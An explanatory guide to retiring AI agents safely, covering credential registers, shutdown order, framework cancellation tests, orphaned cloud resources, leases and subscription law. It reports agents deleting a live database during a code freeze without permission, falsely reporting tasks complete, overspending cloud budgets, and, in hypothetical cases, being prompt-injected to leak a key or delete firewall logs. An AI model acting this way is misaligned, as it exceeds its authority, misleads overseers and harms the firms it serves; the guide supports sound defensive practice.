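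Access logs would show the copying job, since it signs in every night, but they would have no recent entry for a spare key that still works but hasn't been used for six weeks. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets sign-in standards, South (2025) points out that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. The firm might therefore see the owner's name on a 02:00 entry and not investigate.

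These searches work better for checking a register than for replacing one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register of agents with the agents that are live, and the firm can do the same with its keys and servers. A charge for a server missing from the register shows that the agent has a way to rent servers that bypasses the register.

### The register for the records move

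The register below includes the mailbox, the payment card and a sign-in to the firm's cloud account. Although the firm provided these itself, the agent's permission to use them has to end too. In practice, the third column would hold names.

| Entry and day opened | Purpose | Owner | Expiry | How to close it | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sign-in, day 1 | Rents servers and schedules jobs | Office manager | Day 14 | Revoke after all other closing is done | Nothing |
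| API key, day 1 | Opens the new records system | Office manager | Day 14 | Delete in the records system's settings | Nothing |
| Mailbox, day 1 | Letters and orders | Office manager | Day 14 | Remove the agent's access | Nothing |
| Payment card, day 1 | Pays for servers and services | Bookkeeper | Day 14 | Withdraw the agent's permission to pay | Nothing |
| Copying job, day 2 | Carries over each day's changes | Office manager | After the 02:00 run on day 14 | Delete the schedule in the cloud account | API key, cloud sign-in |
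| Two servers, day 2 | Convert the records | Office manager | Day 14 | Stop them, and delete the disks once the owner agrees | Cloud sign-in, card |
| Supplier's permission to take orders, day 3 | Printed letters | Firm's owner | None | Write to the supplier | Mailbox |
| Data-checking subscription, day 4 | Tests addresses and phone numbers | Bookkeeper | Renews on day 34 | Cancel on the service's website | Card |
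| Sub-agent, day 5 | Looks for duplicate customers | Contact at the provider | Day 14 | Ask the provider to stop it and delete its tokens | Its own credentials |

The table shows two problems while they are still easy to fix. The letter to the supplier has no end date, and the owner could send a second letter on day 3 to add one. The firm also cannot close the sub-agent by itself, so before day 14 it needs the provider's agreement to close it.

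### Evidence that agents skip the tidying

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether capable agents clean up without these measures. It tested agents on 12 system administration jobs, such as recovering a crashed database or restoring power to a machine. There were 18 configurations, each pairing a language model with a program that let it issue commands. Each configuration had three attempts at every job, with full administrator rights, a freshly built system and a time limit that was usually 30 minutes.

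Hidden checks then examined what the agents had left behind. The agents passed 1,276 of 1,395 functional checks (91.5%), which tested whether the system worked, and 131 of 162 durability checks (80.9%), which tested whether the repair survived a restart. They passed only 189 of 486 cleanup checks (38.9%), which looked for leftovers such as stale settings.

All the cleanup checks came from two jobs. One recreated an incident at a university computing centre in which users could not fetch their data because a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry. Many agents restored the service, but in 53 of 54 attempts agents left a marker showing the incident as still open. The other job involved the software that distributes work across a computing cluster. Agents passed 188 of its 432 checks for leftover installation files and incorrect limits. Each attempt at the cluster job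 had eight cleanup checks, compared with one for the university job, so the overall pass rate of 38.9% mostly reflects the cluster job.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two jobs cannot establish how often agents fail to clean up in general. None of the leftovers was a live key or a running subscription. The researchers tested no OpenAI models, and several companies have since released newer models. The agents could not see the checks, so some may have missed a requirement they did not know about, which is another reason to include the closing steps in the task instructions.

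Even so, the failure occurred in every configuration, including the one with the highest average score. Gao and colleagues attribute it to agents stopping at a visible sign of success without checking what else remains. For the records agent, the arrival of the last record is an obvious sign of this kind, because the job then appears finished.

### Sending a second agent to clean up

The firm could instead send another agent to clean up after the first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar handover in programming in *SWE-Residual*. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. They then gave five other agents the original request and the unfinished work, without indicating that the earlier attempt had failed.

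Every agent did worse than it had on the same tasks from a clean start. Success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points when the earlier work had changed a code repository, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points when it had changed a whole machine.

In the median repository case, the inherited work already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. When the new agents failed on these cases, they left exactly the same tests failing as before 58.9% to 88.2% of the time. The same agents passed most of those tests when they started afresh, so the failures were not due to a lack of ability. Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias, in which the agent decides what remains to be done based on the inherited work without checking that work against the request.

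In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the earlier changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted after 43 steps without editing a file. It reported that it had implemented the requested encryption package, although 11 hidden tests still failed.

When the new agents could see the first agent's work, they were less likely to change files that the first agent had wrongly left unchanged. They changed such files in 6.7% to 15.0% of runs, compared with 40.5% to 47.9% when they started clean. A cleaning agent that starts from its predecessor's tidy-looking account could overlook a forgotten key in the same way.

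The comparison is limited because Li and colleagues tested unfinished software, not forgotten keys or unpaid bills, although some of the inherited machines still had programs running. Their agents also had no warning that anything was wrong. A warning might help, but it would probably not solve everything, since GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of the 30 failed runs that the researchers sampled. A cleaning agent should at least work from the original instructions and the register, rather than start from the first agent's closing report, and should account for every entry in the register.

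### The order for a planned ending

When the task ends as expected, access should stay in place until nothing else needs it. The last column of the register shows where access could be removed too early.

First, the agent and the sub-agent stop taking on new tasks, so that they can't open new things while somebody is closing the old ones. The firm then closes the jobs and resources. It lets the 02:00 run on day 14 finish, deletes the run's schedule, has the provider stop the sub-agent, and stops the servers.

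Payments should end next, once the servers have stopped. If the bookkeeper withdrew the card earlier, the cloud company might suspend the account for non-payment while its disks held the only converted copy of some records. The data-checking subscription should also run until the service has checked the final batch of addresses.

Credentials should be the last things to close. The API key can be revoked once the copying job is gone, but the cloud sign-in has to stay until the end because it is needed to delete the schedule and the servers. It should be able to delete only what the register lists, and either a person should revoke it or it should expire after a short time.

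Suppose the office manager revokes every credential on the evening of day 13 as a precaution. At 02:00 the copying job cannot sign in, so the changes staff made that day stay in the old system. The agent can no longer stop the servers, so the charges continue. On Monday somebody may rush to finish the job by issuing a new key with wider access than the old one and no entry in the register, which would create another orphaned resource.

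### The order for an emergency

Suppose that on day 8 a hostile email persuades the agent to send its API key to an outsider. If the firm followed the planned order, it would wait for the 02:00 run, shut down the servers, cancel the subscription, and delete the key last. The outsider could copy customer records until the key was deleted.

Letting the agent do the cleanup would be worse, because the outsider may still be influencing it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and deletes the evidence.

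In an emergency, the firm therefore revokes the credentials first: the API key, the cloud sign-in, the agent's access to the mailbox and the card, and whatever credentials the sub-agent holds. A person or a separate cleanup account then closes the rest. The firm has to create this account in advance, with its own credentials that the agent has never held. Otherwise the only sign-in that can delete the servers may be the one the firm has just revoked.

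Whoever takes over should copy the logs and disks before investigating. In one *InfraBench* job, agents had to recover a damaged database, and opening it could erase the data they needed. Gao and colleagues found this mistake in 13 of the 18 configurations. The six agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Under the emergency order, the idle servers keep running up charges and the copying job misses at least one night. The firm can recover from both, because the old system still holds that day's changes, but it cannot call back customer records that an outsider has copied. So it should usually choose the emergency order even when it only suspects that somebody else controls the agent. An exception would be an agent that keeps something vital running, where cutting off access could do more harm than the intruder. The firm should decide before deployment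 how a person would take over such a service.

If the program crashes on day 5, the agent can't clean up after itself. A person can still work through the register in the planned order, as long as nothing suggests that an intruder has the agent's credentials.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

South thinks an organisation should revoke a retired agent's current credentials and also remove the agent's identity from every connected system, because a surviving identity may allow somebody to obtain new credentials. The organisation should act with more urgency if it suspects that somebody has compromised the identity.

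South suggests using SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard that companies use to create and remove employees' accounts in many services at once. A delete instruction would remove an agent's accounts in the same way. When South wrote in October 2025, the extension of SCIM to agents was still an experimental draft. The instruction would also reach only the services that a company has connected. For the records agent, it might remove access to the mailbox and the records system, but it would not notify the supplier or the data-checking service.

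Amazon Web Services gives the most detailed routine for retiring agents in *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl*. It recommends recording each agent's purpose, owner, deployment date and dependencies, and moving the agent through four stages: active, under review, deprecated and decommissioned. Low use triggers a review, not an automatic shutdown, because an agent for tax season or disaster recovery may be idle for months and still be essential.

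This routine suits a company with many long-lived agents better than a firm with a 14-day job. AWS suggests reviewing the whole inventory every quarter, and over 90 days the two forgotten servers would cost $1,728. The routine also measures activity by how often somebody calls the agent, so the records agent would look idle from day 15 while its copying job kept running every night.

Government guidance concentrates on agents in use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give separate advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but have no section on retiring them. Some of their advice would still make retirement easier, especially replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

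Singapore's approach is similar. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department where accountability requires this, and clearly recording delegations. IMDA also recommends that organisations have ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline and agree with outside suppliers on who is responsible for what. The framework's first version, from January 2026, has no chapter on retirement. Singapore published version 1.5 in May, which added guidance on managing agents' identities and controlling changes, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

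In February 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as its task. The United States had made no recommendations by then.

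## Stopping scheduled jobs, sub-agents and cloud resources

Stopping the records agent on day 14 ends one process, the running copy of a program on one computer. The copying job, the sub-agent and the two servers run elsewhere, so somebody has to stop each one.

### Where the work continues

Deleting a schedule doesn't stop a run that has already started. If the office manager deletes the schedule at 02:05, the run that began at 02:00 keeps copying until it finishes. If the manager kills only that run, the schedule starts another one the next night.

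A queue is a stored list of tasks that one program adds to and another works through. If the records agent queues 300 pairs of duplicate customer records for the sub-agent to merge and then stops, the sub-agent still has 300 merges to do. Killing the sub-agent halfway through a merge may not end that merge, because many queues hand out a task again if the program that took it never confirmed finishing it. The safest order is to stop whatever adds tasks, stop whatever takes them, save a copy of the list, and then empty the queue.

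A failed job can also keep retrying after the user has given up on it. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, the blogger artlu describes asking an agent to read in one large text file. The request to the language model never succeeded, so artlu found another method and moved on, but the software around the agent kept retrying the failed job in the background. The retries used up artlu's daily credits in about half an hour, then ran at pay-as-you-go prices for the rest of each day. This went on for about a week and cost a couple of hundred dollars.

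Many cloud accounts have a rule that keeps a set number of servers running by replacing any that disappear. If the agent created such a rule, the rule has to be deleted before the servers, or new servers will replace them.

### What a cancelled agent can still do

Most agents run inside a framework, ready-made code that calls the language model, runs its tools, and provides commands to cancel a run or limit its time. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these commands stop an action already in progress. Each test used a small workflow whose tool wrote a line to a log at the moment its action took effect. Khan cancelled the run or let a deadline pass while the tool was working, then checked whether the tool still wrote the line after the framework reported that the run had stopped. The tests didn't use a language model because they examined the framework's behaviour.

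| Framework | After a reported cancellation | After a deadline passed |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | The action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread; an asynchronous tool stopped | The action landed after the reported timeout |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | The action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread; an asynchronous tool stopped | The action landed after the reported timeout |
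| OpenAI Agents SDK | The action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread; an asynchronous tool stopped | Asynchronous tools stopped; the framework refuses to put its time limit on other tools |
| CrewAI | The action landed if the tool ran on a worker thread | The action landed first, and the timeout report came afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | The action landed even with asynchronous code | The action landed after the reported timeout |

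All six frameworks could therefore report a cancellation and then let the action happen. Three of them, LangGraph, the Microsoft Agent Framework and LangGraph.js, also reported a timeout and then let the action happen. In the versions Khan tested, LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so for these two Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program, as developers would have to.

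Whether cancelling stops a tool depends on how the tool runs. Many tools block the program until they have an answer, so a Python framework often runs them on a worker thread, a second line of execution inside the same program. Cancelling ends the framework's wait for the thread, but the thread keeps running. Asynchronous Python tools hand back control whenever they have to wait, and a cancellation can take effect then. In LangGraph.js, which runs on the JavaScript system Node, the cancel command can't interrupt a promise, JavaScript's placeholder for a result that hasn't arrived yet. Someone who presses "cancel" usually won't know which kind of tool was running.

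The problem persists in more robust software. Khan repeated the tests on Temporal, an engine that records each step of a long job so that the job can resume after a crash. A tool that regularly reported its progress to Temporal received the cancellation and did not carry out its action. Without those progress reports, the same tool completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. A tool that overran its deadline also completed its action. Temporal documents this behaviour, so developers can plan for it.

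The tests show that late actions happen but don't measure how often. Khan also collected 13 incidents from public bug trackers, some of them cancellation failures, so users do run into the problem. The damage is normally limited to the one action in progress, which for the records agent might be one merged customer or one letter. After cancelling, the office manager should wait longer than the slowest tool takes, then check the records system itself instead of trusting the framework's status message.

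### Containers left by cancelled requests

A late action costs more when it starts something that keeps running. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that supplies sandboxes, isolated environments in which coding agents run commands during training. Each sandbox is a pod, a set of one or more containers (packaged programs with their own files) that Kubernetes manages as a unit. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers on a shared group of computers.

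At its peak, one stress test had at least 4,181 more live pods than slots for agents to use them. Kubernetes removed 5,904 pods only when it cleaned up after the whole job.

Cancelling a request can leave surplus pods running. Suppose a program asks Kubernetes for a pod and Kubernetes accepts the request. Before the pod is ready, the program's time limit runs out or somebody cancels the request. The code that should have deleted the pod was part of the cancelled request, so it stops too. The pod then starts even though nothing is waiting for it, and a retry may already have created another.

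Yan and colleagues identify two more ways for a pod to outlive its caller. Kubernetes may store the new pod and then return an error, so the caller proceeds as if no pod exists. A delete instruction may also fail while the caller proceeds as if it had worked.

Sandman keeps cleanup separate from the request for a pod. If a caller cancels, Sandman finishes creating the pod and then either deletes it or keeps it for a later request. After an error, it looks up the pod by name and deletes it only if the pod carries the identifier from Sandman's own request. It retries each deletion until Kubernetes confirms it, but can lose track of pending deletions if its own process closes.

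Yan and colleagues compared systems by starting 300 sandboxes on each and cancelling requests at random moments within ten seconds. Their own system, Sandman, and a rival, agent-sandbox, left nothing behind. OpenSandbox left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. The comparison is somewhat hard on OpenSandbox, because the researchers gave its sandboxes a lifetime of four hours instead of the default ten minutes and had spent more effort tuning Sandman. Even so, the result shows how much can depend on a default lifetime when cancellation misses a sandbox.

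Cancelling can also miss programs inside a sandbox, because a command may start other programs, called child processes, that can keep running after it ends. An older version of Sandman left up to two child processes running after a timeout. The newer version ends the command's whole group of processes, which cleared everything in seven of eight test scenarios. In the eighth, the child process had moved into its own session and kept running until a separate check found it.

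For the records agent, the equivalent would be a third server that the agent requested on day 6 and gave up on after a timeout. Somebody has to check the cloud account for that server, because it may have been created despite the error message.

### Delete, suspend or hand over

If the firm finds a job, sub-agent or cloud resource still running, it can delete it, suspend it, or hand it to a named owner. Suspending it stops it from acting but keeps its data and settings. The right choice depends on what it costs to keep, whether the firm could recover it after a mistake, and whether anyone else depends on it.

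Recoverability should usually matter most. The firm can rent another server in minutes, but it can't recreate a disk that held the only converted copy of some records. Suspension suits such cases if it has an end date; otherwise the resource is still orphaned, although it costs less.

It is harder to see who else depends on a resource. The accounts department may have started using one of the agent's servers to prepare address lists, while the register still describes that server as a tool for converting records. Administrators sometimes switch a resource off and wait for somebody to complain, which they call a scream test. This works for something people use every day, but accounts may not notice for months if it needs the list only once a quarter, so the office manager should also ask the departments what they use.

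Before the firm can hand over the server, the head of accounts has to agree to take it. The firm also has to put the new name in the register, move the server's charges to the accounts department, replace the agent's credentials with the department's own, and set a new expiry date. If the server still uses the agent's credentials, it will fail on the day the firm revokes the agent's access.

| Leftover | Choice | Reason |
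|---|---|---|
| 02:00 copying job | Delete the schedule after its last run and keep a copy of the settings | The firm can recreate the schedule in minutes, but another run could overwrite corrections |
| 300 queued merges | Suspend, and delete once staff have seen the list | Separating two merged customers is slow work |
| Sub-agent | Ask the provider to delete it | Nobody else uses it |
| First server | Stop on day 14, then delete | The conversion is over |
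| Disks of the first server | Keep until the owner has checked the records, with a final date | They may hold the only converted copy |
| Second server, if accounts uses it | Hand over to the head of accounts | Deleting it would stop the department's work |

### When a cleanup deletes too much

Deleting everything that looks unused can destroy something that the agent never created or that somebody still needs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, after running commands it had no permission to run. The agent wasn't closing down a task, but an agent sent to clean up needs much the same power to delete.

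Al Hasan and Biswas also searched the public bug reports of 13 AI coding systems and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. Destructive operations were among the main kinds, and 170 of the incidents involved data loss. These reports show that Replit's case was not isolated, but they don't give a failure rate, because people are more likely to report failures than uneventful use.

A simple cleanup rule can delete too much even without a language model. Yan and colleagues tested a rule that deleted a pod after any error in creating it. In one set of trials, creation failed because another owner already had a pod with the same name, and the rule deleted that owner's pod in all 40 trials. When the cleanup checked ownership first, the pod survived in all 40. These trials used a simulated Kubernetes, but the logic would be the same on a real one.

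If the firm already had an archive server called "records-old", it could easily make this mistake by deleting every server whose name begins with "records". The cleanup should therefore delete only resources whose exact identifiers are in the register, and leave anything else for a person to review.

### Expiry times and leases

If everybody forgets the records agent's two servers on day 14, they cost $576 over 30 days at $0.40 an hour each. If they stop automatically 24 hours after the task ends, they cost $19.20. An automatic expiry time works even when nobody remembers the servers, which is valuable because the agents in *InfraBench* passed few cleanup checks.

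The difficulty is choosing when the 24 hours begin. If they began when the agent rented the servers on day 2, the servers would stop on day 3 with most of the records unconverted. Setting the expiry for the end of day 14 would work if everything went to plan, but if the agent crashed on day 5, the servers would stand idle for nine days and cost the firm $172.80.

A lease handles both cases. It is a permission to keep running that lapses unless somebody renews it. The agent would renew a 24-hour lease each day while it was converting records. If it finished early, crashed or lost its connection, the renewals would cease and the servers would stop within a day. For a price of *p* dollars an hour and a lease of *L* hours, the most the firm can lose after the last renewal is

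*p* × *L* = $0.80 × 24 = $19.20.

A one-hour lease would reduce this to 80 cents, but a network fault lasting an hour would then interrupt the conversion.

The timer that ends a lease on cloud resources has to run in the cloud account, because a crashed agent can't enforce the expiry itself. Renewal should depend on progress with the task rather than on activity, because a leftover copying job can stay active without advancing the task. It is also sensible to set a fixed final date, after which only a person can extend the lease, because a confused agent could otherwise keep renewing it indefinitely.

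Short idle limits may cause less lost work than one would expect. Sandman can keep unused pods ready and remove them after a set idle time. When Yan and colleagues replayed records of past requests, cutting that time from 35 minutes to 5 roughly halved the hours that pods stood unused, and a pod was still ready for between 94.5% and 97.7% of requests. However, requests for the same kind of pod often arrived within seconds of each other in those records. A server that does one job a night would need a far longer limit.

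When a lease expires, the servers should stop but keep their disks, which can be set to expire later. This gives the owner time to find out why the work ended before anything irreversible happens.

An expiry date also forces someone to review resources the firm still wants. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up Microsoft Azure infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, created duplicate services, and gave no warning about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for a setup that should have cost about $30. If the database had needed renewal after a month, the developer would probably have seen the price then.

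### Owner references

Some systems can delete a group of related resources together. In Kubernetes, an object can carry an owner reference, which names another object as its owner. When somebody deletes the owner, Kubernetes also deletes the objects that depend on it. Sandman's pods name the training program's pod as their owner, and in one check Kubernetes removed a leftover pod about 11 seconds after its owner was gone.

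This is a good final safeguard, but it does nothing while the owner still exists. The thousands of surplus pods in the stress test remained because the training job was still running. Sandman also does not regularly search for labelled pods that have no owner, so a pod that escaped deletion for some unforeseen reason could remain. Kubernetes also cannot delete things outside its own cluster, such as the firm's subscription.

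Automatic deletion also removes a dependant even if somebody has started to use it. If both of the records agent's servers belonged to a single "records move" object, deleting that object would remove the server that accounts relies on. The handover would have to change that server's owner reference before the object is deleted.

Amazon Web Services offers something similar through CloudFormation. A developer writes a template that describes servers and other resources, and CloudFormation creates them as a group called a stack. Deleting the stack normally deletes its contents. But if an agent has created many copies of the stack, somebody has to find and delete each one.

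### The DN42 bill

An agent created such copies in May 2026 while trying to index DN42, a volunteer network on which hobbyists practise the technology behind internet backbones. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that on 9 May an account named JertLinc3522, which introduced itself as a friendly AI agent, asked the network's administrators to register it. It said that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The administrators told it to read the registration guide.

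According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection. It also added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. Community members estimated that one server rented for $5 a month could have done the job.

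The agent then deployed its CloudFormation template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set. The operator noticed about a day later, when the charge reached their card. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

The explanation about the repeated template comes from the operator. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, which sells controls on agents' actions, points out that the story is based on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, without records an outsider could check.

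Almost all of the $6,531.30 seems to have come from overspending during the task. The operator stopped the agent after roughly 24 hours and, by Kelly's account, reported the bill to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later, so any resources left running had little time to add to it. A 24-hour expiry on each server would therefore have saved very little of that sum, although it would have limited later charges.

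The servers would have kept running even if the operator had stopped the program and the key had expired the following week, so the operator would also have had to delete each duplicate stack.

### Spending caps and late bills

A budget alert may come too late to prevent such a bill, because AWS billing data can lag behind actual use by up to 24 hours. According to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. An agent that rents servers in a loop can spend thousands of dollars between two updates. Kelly also notes that nobody knows whether the DN42 operator had set up any alert, so we can't conclude from this case that an alert failed.

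For a forgotten server, the delay matters much less. Suppose that when the records task ends, the bookkeeper sets an alert for a further $100 of spending in the agent's cloud account. The two idle servers would reach that amount during the sixth day. Another day's lag would add $19.20, bringing the loss to about $120, which is tolerable compared with $576.

A limit on an agent that spends quickly has to apply when the agent requests a server. AWS lets an organisation refuse requests for expensive types of server, and its quotas can cap how much an account runs at once. With these limits, AWS would have rejected the DN42 agent's first request for five large machines. InfoQ also recommends setting alerts on the log of cloud actions, which records a server launch within minutes, and giving each agent a separate account so that the limits don't disrupt other work.

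Launch limits have the opposite weakness, because they don't affect servers the agent was allowed to rent. A cap of two small servers would hold the records firm's cost to $19.20 a day, but those servers could run at that price for years. AWS can also block new rentals automatically once spending passes a threshold, but the existing servers stay on. The firm needs the cap while the agent is working and the lease after it stops.

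A spending cap must also cover the service that is generating the charges. Kelly points out that many tools for controlling AI costs count only calls to language models, so they would have missed the DN42 agent's servers. A cap on cloud spending would also have missed artlu's retries, which were calls to a language model through a separate provider.

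## Ending subscriptions and permission to pay

The bookkeeper has to close the register entries for both the payment card and the $49 data-checking subscription. Withdrawing the card leaves the subscription contract in place, under which the firm has promised to pay the seller $49 a month. The seller also has permission to charge the card without asking each time. Separately, the agent can start new payments to this seller or to anyone else who accepts the card.

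If the bookkeeper blocks the card on day 14 but doesn't cancel the subscription, the charge on day 34 fails. If the terms renew the subscription until somebody cancels it, the firm still owes the $49. By day 100, three payments have failed and the debt is $147. Replacing the card may not stop the charges, because Visa and Mastercard run services that can send the new number to sellers who have the old one on file.

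If the bookkeeper cancels the contract but leaves the agent with the card, the agent can buy again. Suppose a technician restarts the agent on day 20 to recheck some addresses. The data-checking service refuses its requests, so the agent takes out a new subscription.

| What the firm does | Does the contract end? | Can the seller still charge? | Can the agent still buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels with the seller | Yes, on the date the terms give | It has no right to, but may still have the card on file | Yes |
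| Has the bank stop this seller's charges | No | No | Yes, from other sellers |
| Blocks the card | No | Not on that card | Not with that card |
| Removes the card from the agent's settings | No | Yes | Only if it kept a copy of the number |

The agent signed up with its own email address, so the seller will probably send password resets and the cancellation notice there. The bookkeeper should cancel the subscription while the firm can still read that mailbox, and keep the confirmation in case the seller charges again.

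### Cancelling the contract

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, for business customers as well as consumers. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions took effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives.

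The main federal statute is still the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers that automatically renew online subscriptions to disclose the terms, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims under the Act that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Some states add their own rules. California, for example, requires sellers to let consumers who signed up online cancel online.

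In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets new rules for consumer subscriptions, including reminders before renewal, cooling-off periods and a straightforward way to cancel. The government had postponed bringing these rules into force until autumn 2026 at the earliest, so a subscriber would need to check the start date before relying on them. Older rules give consumers 14 days to cancel most services bought online, but that doesn't help with a subscription that an agent took out two months ago.

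Most of this law protects consumers. The records firm bought its subscription for business, so it may have only the seller's terms to rely on. The bookkeeper should read them before day 34, since some sellers require notice well before a renewal.

### Stopping the seller's charges

A customer can also stop recurring payments through the bank. In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, lets a consumer stop a recurring payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due (eCFR, *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*). A phone call is enough, but if the bank asks for written confirmation, the order lapses unless the consumer provides it within 14 days.

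Suppose a private customer has the same $49 subscription on a debit card, and day 34 is a Wednesday. The customer has to call by Friday, day 29, and should send any written confirmation by day 43.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation E and publishes official comments on it. Its *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers* says that once a bank learns that the customer's authorisation is no longer valid, it must block all future payments of that debit and cannot wait for the seller to stop sending them. If the seller resubmits a payment that the customer has stopped, the bank must continue to refuse it.

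When an AI agent took out the subscription, the seller's permission to collect payments may have been doubtful from the start. Section 1005.10 requires the consumer to authorise recurring transfers in a signed or similarly authenticated writing, and the CFPB says in its comments that the process should show the consumer's identity and assent, which a click by software may not do. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a trade group's report on an autumn 2025 symposium, records that participants were unsure whether an agent can give consent that the law requires from a consumer. A customer who has forgotten what an agent signed up for could raise this point, but a stop-payment order is quicker and doesn't require showing that the permission was invalid.

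Regulation E doesn't cover the firm's business account, because it protects natural persons whose accounts are mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Its right to stop payments also doesn't apply to credit cards. The bookkeeper can still ask the bank to block the seller, but has to rely on the account agreement if the bank refuses.

### When the agent pays after its authority has ended

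Suppose the agent's authority ended on day 14, but on day 20 it spends $300 on software that nobody wants. If it pays with a consumer's debit card, the result depends mostly on whether the consumer has told the bank that the agent's authority ended.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device (a card, code or other means of starting a transfer), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. According to the official comment, if the person given the device, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers until the bank receives notice.

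Dismissing the agent without telling the bank therefore doesn't make the bank liable for the loss. If the consumer hasn't told the bank by day 20, the consumer bears the whole $300. If the consumer told the bank on day 14, the payment can count as unauthorised, and the consumer's share is limited. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the usual caps as $50 for a consumer who reports within two days of discovering the transfer and $500 for one who reports within 60 days, with no cap after that.

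The condition about benefit could cause trouble when a subscription continues after the task ends. If the agent bought another month of address checks and the customer used them, the bank could say that the customer benefited. In a Connecticut credit card case cited by the Consumer Bankers Association, a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting somebody else use his account could not claim that the use was unauthorised, because he had benefited from it.

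### Credit cards and *Walker Bank v. Jones*

A different test applies to credit cards. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" that brings the cardholder no benefit. The limit also covers business cards, so it applies to the records firm. A card issuer can agree on higher liability with a business that gives cards to ten or more employees, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* rules this out for a firm with only three.

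A cardholder may have to pay for charges even after withdrawing permission, because the cap on liability doesn't apply when the user has apparent authority. In *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983), the Supreme Court of Utah held two separated wives liable on this basis. One of them, Betty Jones, had obtained cards for herself and her husband. In November 1977 she wrote to the bank that she would no longer honour his charges. The bank revoked the accounts and asked for the cards back, but both spouses kept using them. She gave up her cards in March 1978, after a bank employee visited her at work. By then, $2,685.70 was owed on the accounts.

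Gloria Harlan added her husband to her account in July 1979 and separated from him within months. She asked the bank to close the account or refuse him credit, but did not return the cards. She said the bank's cash machine had destroyed her own card, though she returned it about three months later. In the meantime somebody, apparently her husband, made several more charges.

Both women argued that their letters had made their husbands' later purchases unauthorised. The court rejected this argument by three votes to two. Each husband had a card with his own name and signature on it, and the majority held that this gave merchants reason to believe he could charge the account. He therefore had apparent authority, so the $50 limit did not apply and liability depended on the wives' contracts with the bank. The majority read those contracts as keeping the wives liable until the bank got the cards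 back.

Justice Durham dissented, joined by Justice Howe. She accepted that a merchant might rely on the card, but here the bank was demanding payment, and it knew that the authority had ended. She also thought that after notice the bank was "in the best position to protect itself, the cardholder and third parties". It could refuse the charges, warn merchants and move the account to a new number, whereas a wife might not know where her husband was. Durham also disagreed with the majority about the contracts. She read returning the cards as a way to close the account, and another clause as ending liability for unauthorised use once the bank had notice.

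She relied on a 1980 order in which the FTC told Shell Oil to stop holding cardholders liable for purchases that a formerly authorised user made after the cardholder had notified the company. The CFPB's current comments also support her, because under them a cardholder is liable for a user who exceeds the authority given only until the cardholder tells the creditor that the person may no longer use the card. But the comments leave the question of apparent authority to state or other law, so a bank could still cite *Walker*.

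Durham's view suits AI agents better. The majority assumed that a cardholder could recover the card and hand it in, but nobody can recover every copy of a card number from a program and its backups. The bank can make the number useless in seconds. The visible sign the majority relied on is also missing, because an agent that types the firm's card number into a website doesn't show the merchant a card in its own name. The merchant may think the firm itself is ordering.

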